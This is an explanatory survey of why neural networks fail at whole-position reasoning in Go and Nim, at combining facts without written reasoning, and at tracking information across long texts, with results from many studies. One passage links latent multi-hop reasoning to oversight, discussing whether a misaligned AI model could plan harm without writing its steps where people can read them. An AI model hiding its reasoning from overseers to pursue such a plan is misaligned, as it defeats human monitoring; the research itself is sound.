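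Ladders are much more common than large rings and contain no loop to count twice, so neither rarity nor Wu's double counting can explain the convolutional network's low score. The difficulty of relaying information over long distances can explain it. Search also handles ladders well, because most of the moves are forced and a program can play the sequence out. In the discussion of Wu's theory, a member of Wang's team noted that developers had already fixed the ladder weakness with targeted measures, so nobody could use it to beat the top programs consistently.

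### Nim

Nim is a much simpler game in which the right move always depends on the whole position. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The complete rule for winning starts by splitting each heap into different powers of two, so that a heap of 5 becomes 4 + 1 and a heap of 9 becomes 8 + 1. If every power appears an even number of times across all the heaps, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by moving so that every power appears an even number of times.

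Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 contain one 8, two 4s, one 2 and five 1s, so the 8s, 2s and 1s are out of balance. The only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 in that heap and two 4s, two 2s and four 1s overall.

In Nim, the rule for who is winning depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. If one heap is hidden, a player may learn nothing about who is winning from the others, whereas a Go player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess. A network that learns by gradually improving rough guesses therefore has few useful guesses to improve on in Nim.

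In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program on Nim with the same kind of self-play and search that KataGo uses. With five heaps, the program's estimate of who was winning reached 90% accuracy. Accuracy was a little over 60% with six heaps and stayed near 50% with seven, even though the seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than Go.

The five-heap program's failure is the closest to KataGo's failure with rings. From the starting position, its network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, taking 8 from the heap of 9. Search did not correct the mistake. Going by the reported shares, the winning move got a single visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in more than four million.

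Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which can win from the normal starting position, and an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can legally arise. A champion can steer games into positions it knows. KataGo's record against people suggests it is close to a champion at Go, but the ring attack shows it is not an expert.

A milder version of the problem occurs in chess. In an endgame composed to imitate Nim, the policy of Leela Chess Zero, a strong self-play program, assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but search corrected the mistake after examining only three positions.

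Two control experiments support the idea that parity causes the trouble in Nim. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the table picked winning moves about twice as accurately as the network, but it was no better at judging who was ahead. In the second, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The network learned this game within ten rounds of training. But the second control changes more than parity, since the best move in that game is always to take a single counter, which is easy to learn.

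The experiments were also small. The program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, and its recurrent network read the heaps in order even though their order is irrelevant. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they have not shown that self-play programs cannot master Nim. Earlier researchers had built networks that compute parity perfectly by setting the weights by hand, so the difficulty is in learning those weights from examples.

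Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, trained networks without self-play, using a million 20-heap positions labelled with all the correct moves. A network that saw only the current position still chose a correct move about 8% of the time, which is close to chance. So the failure can occur without noisy results from self-play.

A second network was also given the position before the opponent's last move, and it eventually chose the right move more than 99.99% of the time. In every training example, the earlier position was balanced, so any imbalance had to come from the one heap the opponent had just changed. If that heap went from 7 (4 + 2 + 1) to 2, the number of 4s and the number of 1s across all the heaps are now odd, and the right reply makes both even again. The network no longer has to combine 20 heaps, because it can find the imbalance by comparing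 two versions of a single heap.

The shortcut works only if the earlier position was balanced. In matches from random starting positions, without search, networks that saw two positions won just 59.6% of games against networks that saw one, although both groups included half-trained versions. With 200 simulations per move, the networks that saw two positions won 79.5%.

A large ring comes up in fewer than one in a thousand games of Go, so KataGo could do very well without learning a rule for rings. Rarity does not explain the failure in Nim, where every position calls for the parity rule and the networks still did not learn it when they were given only the current heaps.

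## When do language models fail to combine facts they know?

In a 2023 paper, Ofir Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap with two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. Each hop is a fact the model has to follow to reach the answer. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. The question doesn't name him, so the model has to identify him itself. The gap persisted in GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion weights, so greater size alone did not remove it.

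A model that wrongly answers "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" has failed to combine facts only if it can separately answer "Who performed *Imagine*?" and "Who was John Lennon's spouse?" Right answers need checking too, because a model can get the final answer without using the intermediate fact. If a question asks for the spouse of a film's director, and the spouse also starred in the film, a model may be right just by guessing a famous cast member. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to rule out such shortcuts.

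### Links in the prompt

Detkov and colleagues ran their *ImplicitHop* tests in October 2026 on 15 open models with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion weights. The models had to answer without written reasoning. In the first test, the prompt lists the links of a random network with 50 to 60 points. Each point has a meaningless two-letter label and, on average, about three links. The questions are about the points at an exact distance from a starting point, counted along the shortest path. The table shows results for three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The other twelve followed the same pattern.

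| Task | One link away | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Name one point at this distance | 99–100% | 9–40% at two links, 12–24% at three |
| Say whether a given point is at this distance | 93–100% | 49–56% at three links |
| List all points at this distance | 71–100% | at most 12% from two links on |
| Count the points at this distance | 43–69% | at most 16% from two links on |

The naming task gives the clearest evidence, because the models hardly ever got the one-link version wrong. In a network like this, about eight points lie two links from the start and perhaps a dozen lie three links away, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time at two links and a little under 25% at three. The models did no better than guessing at three links. The counting task is weaker evidence, because the models often miscounted even the direct neighbours.

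### Facts in memory

The second test uses real facts from Wikidata, a public database, in chains of up to six hops. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a two-hop chain. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with an obvious shortcut, such as a direct link between two entities that weren't next to each other in the chain. When a model had to rely on memory, they scored it only on chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact.

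The three large models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory. They had got every part of these questions right, so the 36–63% they missed is their composition gap. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12% correctly.

The models did much better when the prompt stated the facts. In that version, every entity had an invented name, so the models could not rely on memory, and the prompt also included 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. But Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six, and the other two models were at chance by six.

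A third version stated the facts under their real names, which let the models use the prompt and their memory together. Accuracy at six hops was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. Some of that gain may come from guessing, because real names help a model rule out implausible answers.

The same models answered all the two-hop chains in the prompt but usually failed to name a point two links away in a network that was also in the prompt, probably because the network branches. Each step in the chains has only one continuation, since each film has one director and the director has one year of birth. A point in the network has several neighbours, each with several more, and the model also has to leave out the starting point and its direct neighbours. With the facts in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to keep track of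 the search.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how the gap changes with model size. They showed each model ten examples, such as book titles paired with the author's year of birth, and then a new title to complete, without asking a question in words. Their widest comparison used four tasks with 100 examples each: giving the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the capital of the country where a park lies, the birth year of a book's author, and double a sum.

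| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Model size does help, unlike in the GPT-3 results, but each increase helped less than the one before. The gap was no smaller for the Llama model with 405 billion weights than for the one with 70 billion.

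The last two rows compare a model that answers at once with a reasoning model of the same generation, which could write up to 2,000 tokens first. The fall from 49% to 18% is the largest relative improvement, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published how the two models differ, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that both may be able to use external tools. The fall for DeepSeek may be smaller partly because the token limit cut some of R1's reasoning short. Exact-match grading probably adds to all these gaps, since many words have more than one reasonable opposite, and a model that picks a different one and translates it correctly gets no credit.

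The gap also depends heavily on the task. In the 3-billion-weight Llama model, it ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks. How often the model got all the parts right did not predict how often it got the whole right.

### Going straight to the answer

A model that gives the right answer may not have combined any facts. To see what happens inside the model before it answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which treats the activations at an intermediate layer as if they came from the last layer and converts them into a ranking of words. If the model first finds a film's director and then the director's year of birth, the director's name should rise to the top of the ranking somewhere in the middle layers, and the year should then replace it.

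On some tasks, the 3-billion-weight Llama model produced an intermediate answer before the final one. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, for example, the English opposite appeared first. But when it went from a film to its director's year of birth, the director's name never appeared at any layer, even though the final answers examined were correct and the model could name the director when asked. The split was fairly sharp, since in 82% of examples the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten.

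The route is related to how the model represents words. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word when it enters the model, and the model has a similar list for each word it can produce. For some tasks, adding one fixed set of numbers to the embedding of any input gives roughly the list for the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the less sign there was of a middle step, and how well it worked accounted for about 65% of the variation in that sign between tasks. The model seems to have learned the tasks where it worked well as a single association from input to answer.

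Models can answer correctly by either route, and the presence of a middle step was only weakly related to accuracy. The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form, although a second method of reading the activations and experiments that altered them gave similar results. Still, the finding shows that correct two-hop answers don't prove that a model can combine facts in general, because a direct association works only for the kinds of question for which the model has learned one.

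### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

Researchers can exclude direct associations by using invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 trios of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the two facts of each trio in separate documents, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 of the trios, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without the reasoning written out, to teach the models the task. They tested the models on the other 243 trios.

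The models recalled the single facts perfectly and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly with written reasoning, but did no better than chance without it. The two models that Balesni and colleagues could check assigned the correct city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other answers. Storing the two facts in a favourable order of layers didn't help, and neither did training the network to represent the spouse partway through.

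Llama 3 8B did much better when the two facts of a trio appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained them along with ten other trios. But a model trained on documents that contain both facts may succeed without combining them. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a person's name and a city always occur in the same document, the model can learn to predict the city directly from the name.

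Their last experiment is better evidence that models can combine facts. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts involving real things, such as that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. No text links her to the creator of Scala, so the model could not have learned that association directly. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without written reasoning. Because it knew only about 65% of the real facts, this is roughly a third of the score it could have reached by combining facts perfectly.

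Models fail completely when the second fact is invented. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has seen an invented spouse's name only as the answer to one question and the subject of another, and the form in which it produces the name may not help it look up the next fact. They were surprised that a real second fact helped, and did not explain why.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, which let them control everything the models read. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. Models trained only on these biographies correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The result was the same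 for models with 124 million and 774 million weights.

Karmim and colleagues then added combined statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, but only for one group of people. They further trained the model on two-hop questions about three-quarters of this group. With the best mixture of statements, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. It answered only 1% correctly for people outside the group, although it still recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for everyone.

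The 76% may be due largely to memory. Statements that left out the friend's name raised two-hop accuracy to between 54% and 71%, while statements that included it, and so showed how the two facts connect, left accuracy at 2%. If the models had been learning to combine facts, the statements with the name should have helped too. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

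They also argue that something must have appeared in combined statements before a model can use it in a two-hop answer without written reasoning. For larger models, this can't be true of the person the question starts from, because the fictional Scala enthusiast had never appeared in any such statement. Scala itself, though, had appeared in many contexts before the experiment began. The two results are compatible if the model only needs to have previously used the middle of the chain, here Scala, as an intermediate step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports supporting evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write out its reasoning. A model is more likely to have learned a widely discussed fact in both of the forms it needs for a direct answer.

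### Frontier models without written reasoning

Most of the models discussed so far are small or at least a year old. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested stronger ones on questions that chain unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Probably no one has written down the answer to such a question, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

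GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores.

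These figures are higher because Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more tokens to process but no more information. Without the added numbers, Gemini's two-hop score was 46% and Opus 4's was 17%. This suggests that models fail partly because they do too little computation between reading the question and answering it.

Language models combine facts more reliably when they can recall them at the same time than when they must work out one before looking up the next. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0% on the same two tasks. These models can easily name an element from its atomic number, but here they needed the sum first,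 whereas they could recall the two numbers at the same time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, wrote 24 puzzles and gave each one at least 20 times to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every puzzle. In four of the puzzles, the last steps are to find the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. These four puzzles differ in how many steps come before these.

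| Where the chain begins | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was small and informal. With 50 attempts each, the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance, but the drop to 20% is too large for that. Astra surely knows where Einstein was born, so adding that fact lowers accuracy much more than its difficulty alone would suggest.

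GPT-6 Astra may no longer have a measurable gap between knowing facts and combining them in chains of lookups, where obscure knowledge matters less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that it answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63%. The open models in *ImplicitHop* are therefore a poor guide to what the best closed models can do.

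Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's design. Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once, so a fact that it needs late in a chain may still be available on the next pass. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general intelligence, but Subramani finds that explanation uninformative without a mechanism.

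The answer matters for oversight because people can read a model's plans if it can't reason in several steps without writing them down. This is partly why Balesni and colleagues began their work. They warn against relying too heavily on trivia questions to judge this ability, since the facts a model would need for a harmful plan might be in its prompt, or be easier to use from memory than trivia. Greenblatt doubts that a misaligned model would have those facts in its prompt when it had its best chance to do harm, but he expects them to be much more closely connected than the unrelated facts in his questions.

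### With written reasoning

The strongest reply is that hardly anyone needs a model to answer such questions without writing out the intermediate steps. Once a model has written "John Lennon", it only has to answer an ordinary single-fact question. In the experiments with invented spouses, the same models with the same knowledge went from chance to mostly correct answers when they were allowed to write out the steps.

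Reasoning nearly eliminates this failure in strong models. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right and, with reasoning, 96.8% of the questions that combine two to four of them. If its only errors were independent mistakes on single facts, it would score about 99% on the combined questions, so the remaining failure to combine facts is about two percentage points. Greenblatt judged the errors to be real, not caused by faulty questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick found much larger gaps, of 18% and 31%, in reasoning models, but those models are older, and the token limit and strict grading may both have lowered their scores.

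Weaker models benefit less. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents and a question that needed both. They translated these from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and discarded any question that the models could answer with only one of the documents. Most of their results are for Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights.

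Translation lowered scores mainly at the second hop. Putting the document with the final answer into a different language from the question reduced them by an average of 8.5 points out of 100 across the models, compared with 0.8 for the document with the bridge. Gemma was less sensitive than the others, losing 2.8 points when the answer document was translated.

Meng and colleagues also asked Gemma each sub-question separately. When everything was in one language, Gemma had answered both sub-questions correctly in 3% to 18% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. When the languages differed, the range was 5% to 11%. Mixing languages therefore did not increase the share of errors made despite knowing both parts, although it produced more errors overall. These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so they are not composition gaps, which are shares of the cases with both parts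 right.

The opposite pattern was also common. Of the Chinese questions that Gemma answered correctly using documents in other languages, it had failed the first sub-question in 33%. The first document still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' measured influence on the answer, so Gemma had not simply ignored it. Gemma was apparently using information about the bridge that it could not produce when asked. Testing the parts separately can therefore underestimate what information a model has available, and the composition gap excludes these cases.

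When Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly but got the combined question wrong, asking it to think step by step helped only somewhat. Giving it the two sub-questions to work through helped much more, raising its average score on these cases from 7 to 40 out of 100, measured by how many words its answer shared with the correct one. So a good part of the failure was in finding the right steps, which the model still has to do itself when it reasons in writing. But 40 is still low for questions whose parts the model had already answered correctly, even allowing for correct answers worded slightly differently.

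## Why is finding facts in a long text easier than reasoning over them?

Suppose a long delivery log contains three lines, many pages apart: "Ana gave her parcel to Ben", "Dan gave his parcel to Eve" and "Ben gave Carl the parcel he was carrying". A question about the log can require retrieval, aggregation or tracking.

Retrieval means finding one item. To say who received Dan's parcel, a reader needs only the line about Dan. Aggregation means combining many items. To count how many people gave a parcel away, a reader has to find every such line, but their order doesn't matter. Tracking means following a value through successive changes. If Ana gives her parcel to Ben and Ben gives it to Carl, the line that shows Carl has it doesn't mention Ana. A reader who searches only for Ana's name will stop at Ben. To see that the line about Carl matters, the reader must already know that Ben has Ana's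 parcel.

Aggregation and tracking both depend on retrieval, but a model that can find every line may still get the count or the final holder wrong. When models followed short chains of facts in a prompt, they were tracking on a small scale. In a long text, more irrelevant material separates the links.

### One model, three operations

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested all three operations on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. For retrieval, the model had to reproduce four conspicuous strings planted at fixed positions in the text. For aggregation, it had to name the most common words. For tracking, it had to follow six dependent updates to variables.

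| Length of text (tokens) | Retrieval | Aggregation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 16,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| 28,000 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

With only 30 trials per length, the fall in aggregation to 90% could be chance, but the fall in tracking to about 30% is too large to be. The model followed all six updates perfectly in a short text, so it had the skill to track them.

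Small errors in finding the updates probably can't explain the fall either. At each length the model found all 120 planted strings, which would be unlikely if its miss rate were much above 2.5%. Six steps that each fail 2.5% of the time would all succeed in about 86% of trials, since 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86. For all six to succeed in only 30% of trials, each would have to fail about 18% of the time.

This calculation assumes that updates are as easy to find as planted strings, but they may well be harder to find because they stand out less. Verma also notes that the three tasks used different generators and scoring rules, so the comparison is only partly controlled. A stricter test would be to ask the model for each update separately, using the same text.

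Two larger models of the same family, with 14 and 32 billion weights, scored 30 out of 30 on tracking at all three lengths, as did the newer Qwen3.5-9B. So only one small model failed at these lengths, though a longer text or more updates might make the others fail too.

An earlier version of the retrieval test shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. The model found all the strings in 25% of trials with four strings and 85% of trials with eight, although more strings should make the task harder. The program that built the texts had put more of the eight strings near the end. Verma threw the result out and fixed the positions.

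### Position and distraction

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, studied the effect of position by putting a grade-school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. The rest of the text consisted of similar problems with solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Each condition had 50 problems.

MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, got 96% of problems right when they came at the end of a 64,000-token text filled with other, solved problems, but only 8% when they were in the middle. When the surrounding text was unrelated prose of the same length, moving the problem to the middle made almost no difference. So length and position weren't enough to cause the drop in this model, and the surrounding text also had to be similar to the problem.

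The wrong answers support this. Across the five models in the first round of tests, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the text matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. For problems at the end, 22% did, which is probably mostly coincidence, because the answers are often small whole numbers. When Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle but added a second copy at the end, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy returned to 96%.

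The position of the relevant material in a text can affect a weaker model's performance even when the surrounding text isn't distracting. Qwen 2.5-7B scored about 30 points lower when the material was in the middle of unrelated prose, at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

None of these failures involves combining distant facts, because everything the model needs is in one short problem. So a low score on a long-text reasoning test may only mean that the model lost track of the question. But Zhang and colleagues moved only the question, so their results don't show how well a model uses evidence from the middle of a text when the question comes last.

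Newer models from the same companies do better when the problem they must answer is surrounded by solved problems. At 64,000 tokens, three of the four lost at most 4 points when that problem was in the middle of the text, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. When the surrounding problems were unsolved, all four still lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length of the text. Part of this loss may come from confusion about which problem to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate that confusion from an effect of position.

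### Copying errors after reasoning

A model may fail to reproduce an item from a long text even when it has identified exactly which item to look for. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models with 7 to 8 billion weights a long dictionary that paired numbers with random strings. In one task the prompt gave the number to look up, and in the other the model first had to solve a maths problem to find it.

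In texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B found the right string 80.6% of the time when the prompt named the number, but only 27.1% of the time when the model had to work the number out. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B fell from 72.9% to 53.4% in texts of that length, and from 37.0% to 14.9% in texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mistakes in the maths explain little of these drops, since accuracy on the maths problems stayed high.

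Whitecross and Rahimi then took responses in which the model had solved the maths problem and cut them off where it began to look up the string. They inserted the correct number and the exact beginning of the dictionary entry, so the model only had to copy the rest. Llama's accuracy was still only 40.7%, about half its accuracy on direct lookup, and Qwen3's was 52.5%. In one example, Qwen3 correctly calculated 2880 but produced the same wrong string with and without the help.

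Most of the loss therefore seems to come from copying rather than from choosing what to look up. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text a model writes while reasoning distracts it, but they did not test this directly, which would take a comparison with the same amount of unrelated text. Added length is an unlikely cause, because Qwen3 wrote only about 400 more tokens in the reasoning task than in direct lookup.

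In a long text, written reasoning can therefore make the next lookup less reliable, at least in models of this size.

### Missing integration

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) is a test that depends much more on how facts relate to one another. It consists of 24 invented criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. In a typical question, a lab sample was contaminated, and the model must work out which conclusions no longer hold and which still have independent support. A program generated a graph of what depends on what, and language models then turned it into prose.

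Eight models given the whole case file in their prompt averaged 14.8%. Two of them were also tested with the underlying graph instead of the prose, and averaged 54.2%. Because the first average includes six other models, it is better to compare each model's own scores. GPT-5.1 rose from 20.3% to 53.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 15.3% to 54.6%.

Both models used more tokens per question with the graph (about 79,000 and 95,000) than with the prose (about 65,000 and 68,000), so the graph was not easier to read because it was shorter. But the graph states the links between facts outright and also saves the model from searching through prose, so the improvement comes from help with both finding facts and combining them.

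Another of Arya's comparisons separates these two better. Arya tested systems that search the case file and pass only the most relevant excerpts, totaling under 10,000 tokens, to the same two models. Accuracy was 20.6% when the excerpts contained all the evidence a question needed and 1.3% when some was missing. The models usually failed even with all the evidence and most of the distracting text removed, which is the strongest sign in these studies that integration itself is the problem.

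The models also had trouble when the graph gave them the links. On questions that ask for a chain of evidence in causal order, accuracy with the graph fell from 100% for chains of three or four links to 50% for chains of ten. If every link had the same independent chance of error, 50% accuracy at ten links would imply about 76% at four, not 100%, so each link seems to be harder to get right in a longer chain.

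Difficulty with integration explains only part of RECON's low scores. The best model got only 35% right in a category meant as a control, which has simple questions about times and the order of events. Some of the official answers are also debatable, since the majority view of three human annotators matched them on 86.3% of the questions checked. People who received just the relevant evidence scored 63.0% on a sample of 60 questions, not far above the models with the graph.

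These studies make a single cause unlikely. Distraction explains the collapse of MiMo-v2-Flash, and copying errors explain much of the loss in the dictionary task. Neither explains RECON's failures when the evidence was short and complete. Qwen3-8B's trouble with tracking could have any of these causes, because Verma's experiment varied only the task and the length.

### Keeping a running total

A transformer aggregates information from different positions mainly by taking weighted averages, and an average doesn't preserve counts. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, illustrate this with the lists (0, 2) and (1), which both average 1. Adding a 0 to each gives averages of 2/3 and 1/2, so the old average isn't enough to work out the new one. Counting distinct names is harder still, because a repeated name changes an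 average but shouldn't change the count. The argument applies to a single averaging step and doesn't show that a whole network can't count.

Song and colleagues therefore kept a separate summary, called a HyperLogLog sketch, outside the model. A fixed rule assigns each name to one of 2,048 slots and gives it a score, and each slot keeps its highest score. A repeated name changes nothing, because it always gets the same slot and score. More distinct names tend to push the scores up, so the scores can be used to estimate how many distinct names there were. With *m* slots, the typical error is about 1.04/√*m*, or 2.3% for 2,048 slots, however long the text is.

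This test used questions made from OOLONG, a benchmark for aggregating information across long lists of records. For example, a model might have to decide whether to act on an error at once, under a rule that requires reports from more than 100 different users. The table covers the 94 questions whose text fitted in the prompt.

| Model | Best result from the text alone | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
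| Qwen 3.6 (35 billion weights) | 57.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 79.8% | 100% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so Qwen's 57.4% is barely better than guessing. Song and colleagues' headline gains of 61 and 56 points are larger, but the models working from the text alone were marked wrong on 80 texts that were too long for the prompt, and those gains include them.

The summaries came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could build them itself. It does show that the hard part was getting the total from the records. Both models nearly always decided correctly once they had the total, and when Song and colleagues supplied a false one, the models followed it in 93% and 100% of cases.

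A simpler remedy is to have the model write a program that does the counting. On 1,200 of these questions, both models got 100% this way, compared with 91.1% and 99.3% with the summaries. With the program, Qwen used an average of 1,260 tokens per question and Gemma used 209, instead of about two.

### Copying from the text exactly

To prevent copying errors, Whitecross and Rahimi let a model quote directly from the text while it reasons. The model writes a special marker when it needs a passage, and until it writes a closing marker, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the prompt or in the model's earlier output. The model can still choose the wrong passage, but it can't misquote one. It learns when to quote by training on about 1,800 worked examples, then through reinforcement learning that rewards both finding the right evidence and answering correctly.

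On the dictionary task with a maths problem, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23.0% to 97.6% in shorter texts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in longer ones. Part of the gain comes from the training alone. With the same training but no restriction on what it could write between the markers, the model averaged 72.1% on this task, compared with 92.8% with the restriction.

The method also helped on RULER, a collection of artificial long-text tasks, where it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.8% to 82.9% at 128,000 tokens. It hardly helped with questions about long documents (33.2 to 35.5 points) or with summaries (41.3 to 44.0), and a Llama model with the same training got worse at both. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the remaining difficulty on these tasks is less in finding evidence than in combining it.

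### Splitting and rereading

Another approach is to split the text among several calls to a model. This suits aggregation, because partial results can be merged. Song and colleagues built summaries from up to 256 segments of a text, and the merged result was exactly the same as from a single pass.

Tracking is harder to split across calls, because a model that starts in the middle of the delivery log lacks the earlier entries showing who has Ana's parcel. The calls can run in order, each passing notes to the next, but a model may leave out a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. If the log recorded the handover to Carl before the one to Ben, nothing would yet connect Carl to Ana's parcel, so the model might leave his name out of its notes.

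In *MemReread*, Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) address this by having the model reread the text. The model reads in segments of 5,000 tokens and keeps notes. If the notes are not enough at the end, it writes a more specific question and rereads the whole text guided by that question, up to three times. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to do this and tested it on questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, in texts of up to a million tokens.

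| System | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million | Average of eight lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only (4 billion weights) | 68.0% | 43.8% | 39.8% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Notes and rereading (4 billion) | 70.3% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | 72.7% | 70.3% | 53.1% | 25.8% | 56.8% |

Rereading lets Ji and colleagues' small model match the far larger DeepSeek on average, though DeepSeek is clearly better at 32,000 tokens and much worse at a million. The small model also had special training for this kind of question. Its accuracy still falls by 25 points between the shortest and longest texts, although its prompt never exceeds 8,000 tokens. Splitting the text makes each prompt short, but the model still has to decide what to keep, and a longer text gives it more chances to decide wrongly.

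### The strongest models

Retrieval from very long texts is close to solved. In September 2026 OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra on MRCR, a test in which a model must pick out one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. Astra scored 100.0% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links through a long text as well as find them. It fills the prompt with the links of a large network, much as Detkov and colleagues did in their shorter test. "Parents" questions ask for every point that links directly to a given point, so the model has to find many lines but doesn't have to follow a chain. "BFS" (breadth-first search) questions ask for the points at a certain distance from a given point, so each step depends on the one before. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise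 both missing and wrong points. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, attributes the following scores to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June.

| Model | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, 1 million | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

Both kinds of question use the same kind of text, so this comparison is cleaner than Verma's. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower when it had to follow links step by step (BFS) than when it only had to collect them. Some of that difference may arise because BFS answers can contain more nodes, which creates more chances for error.

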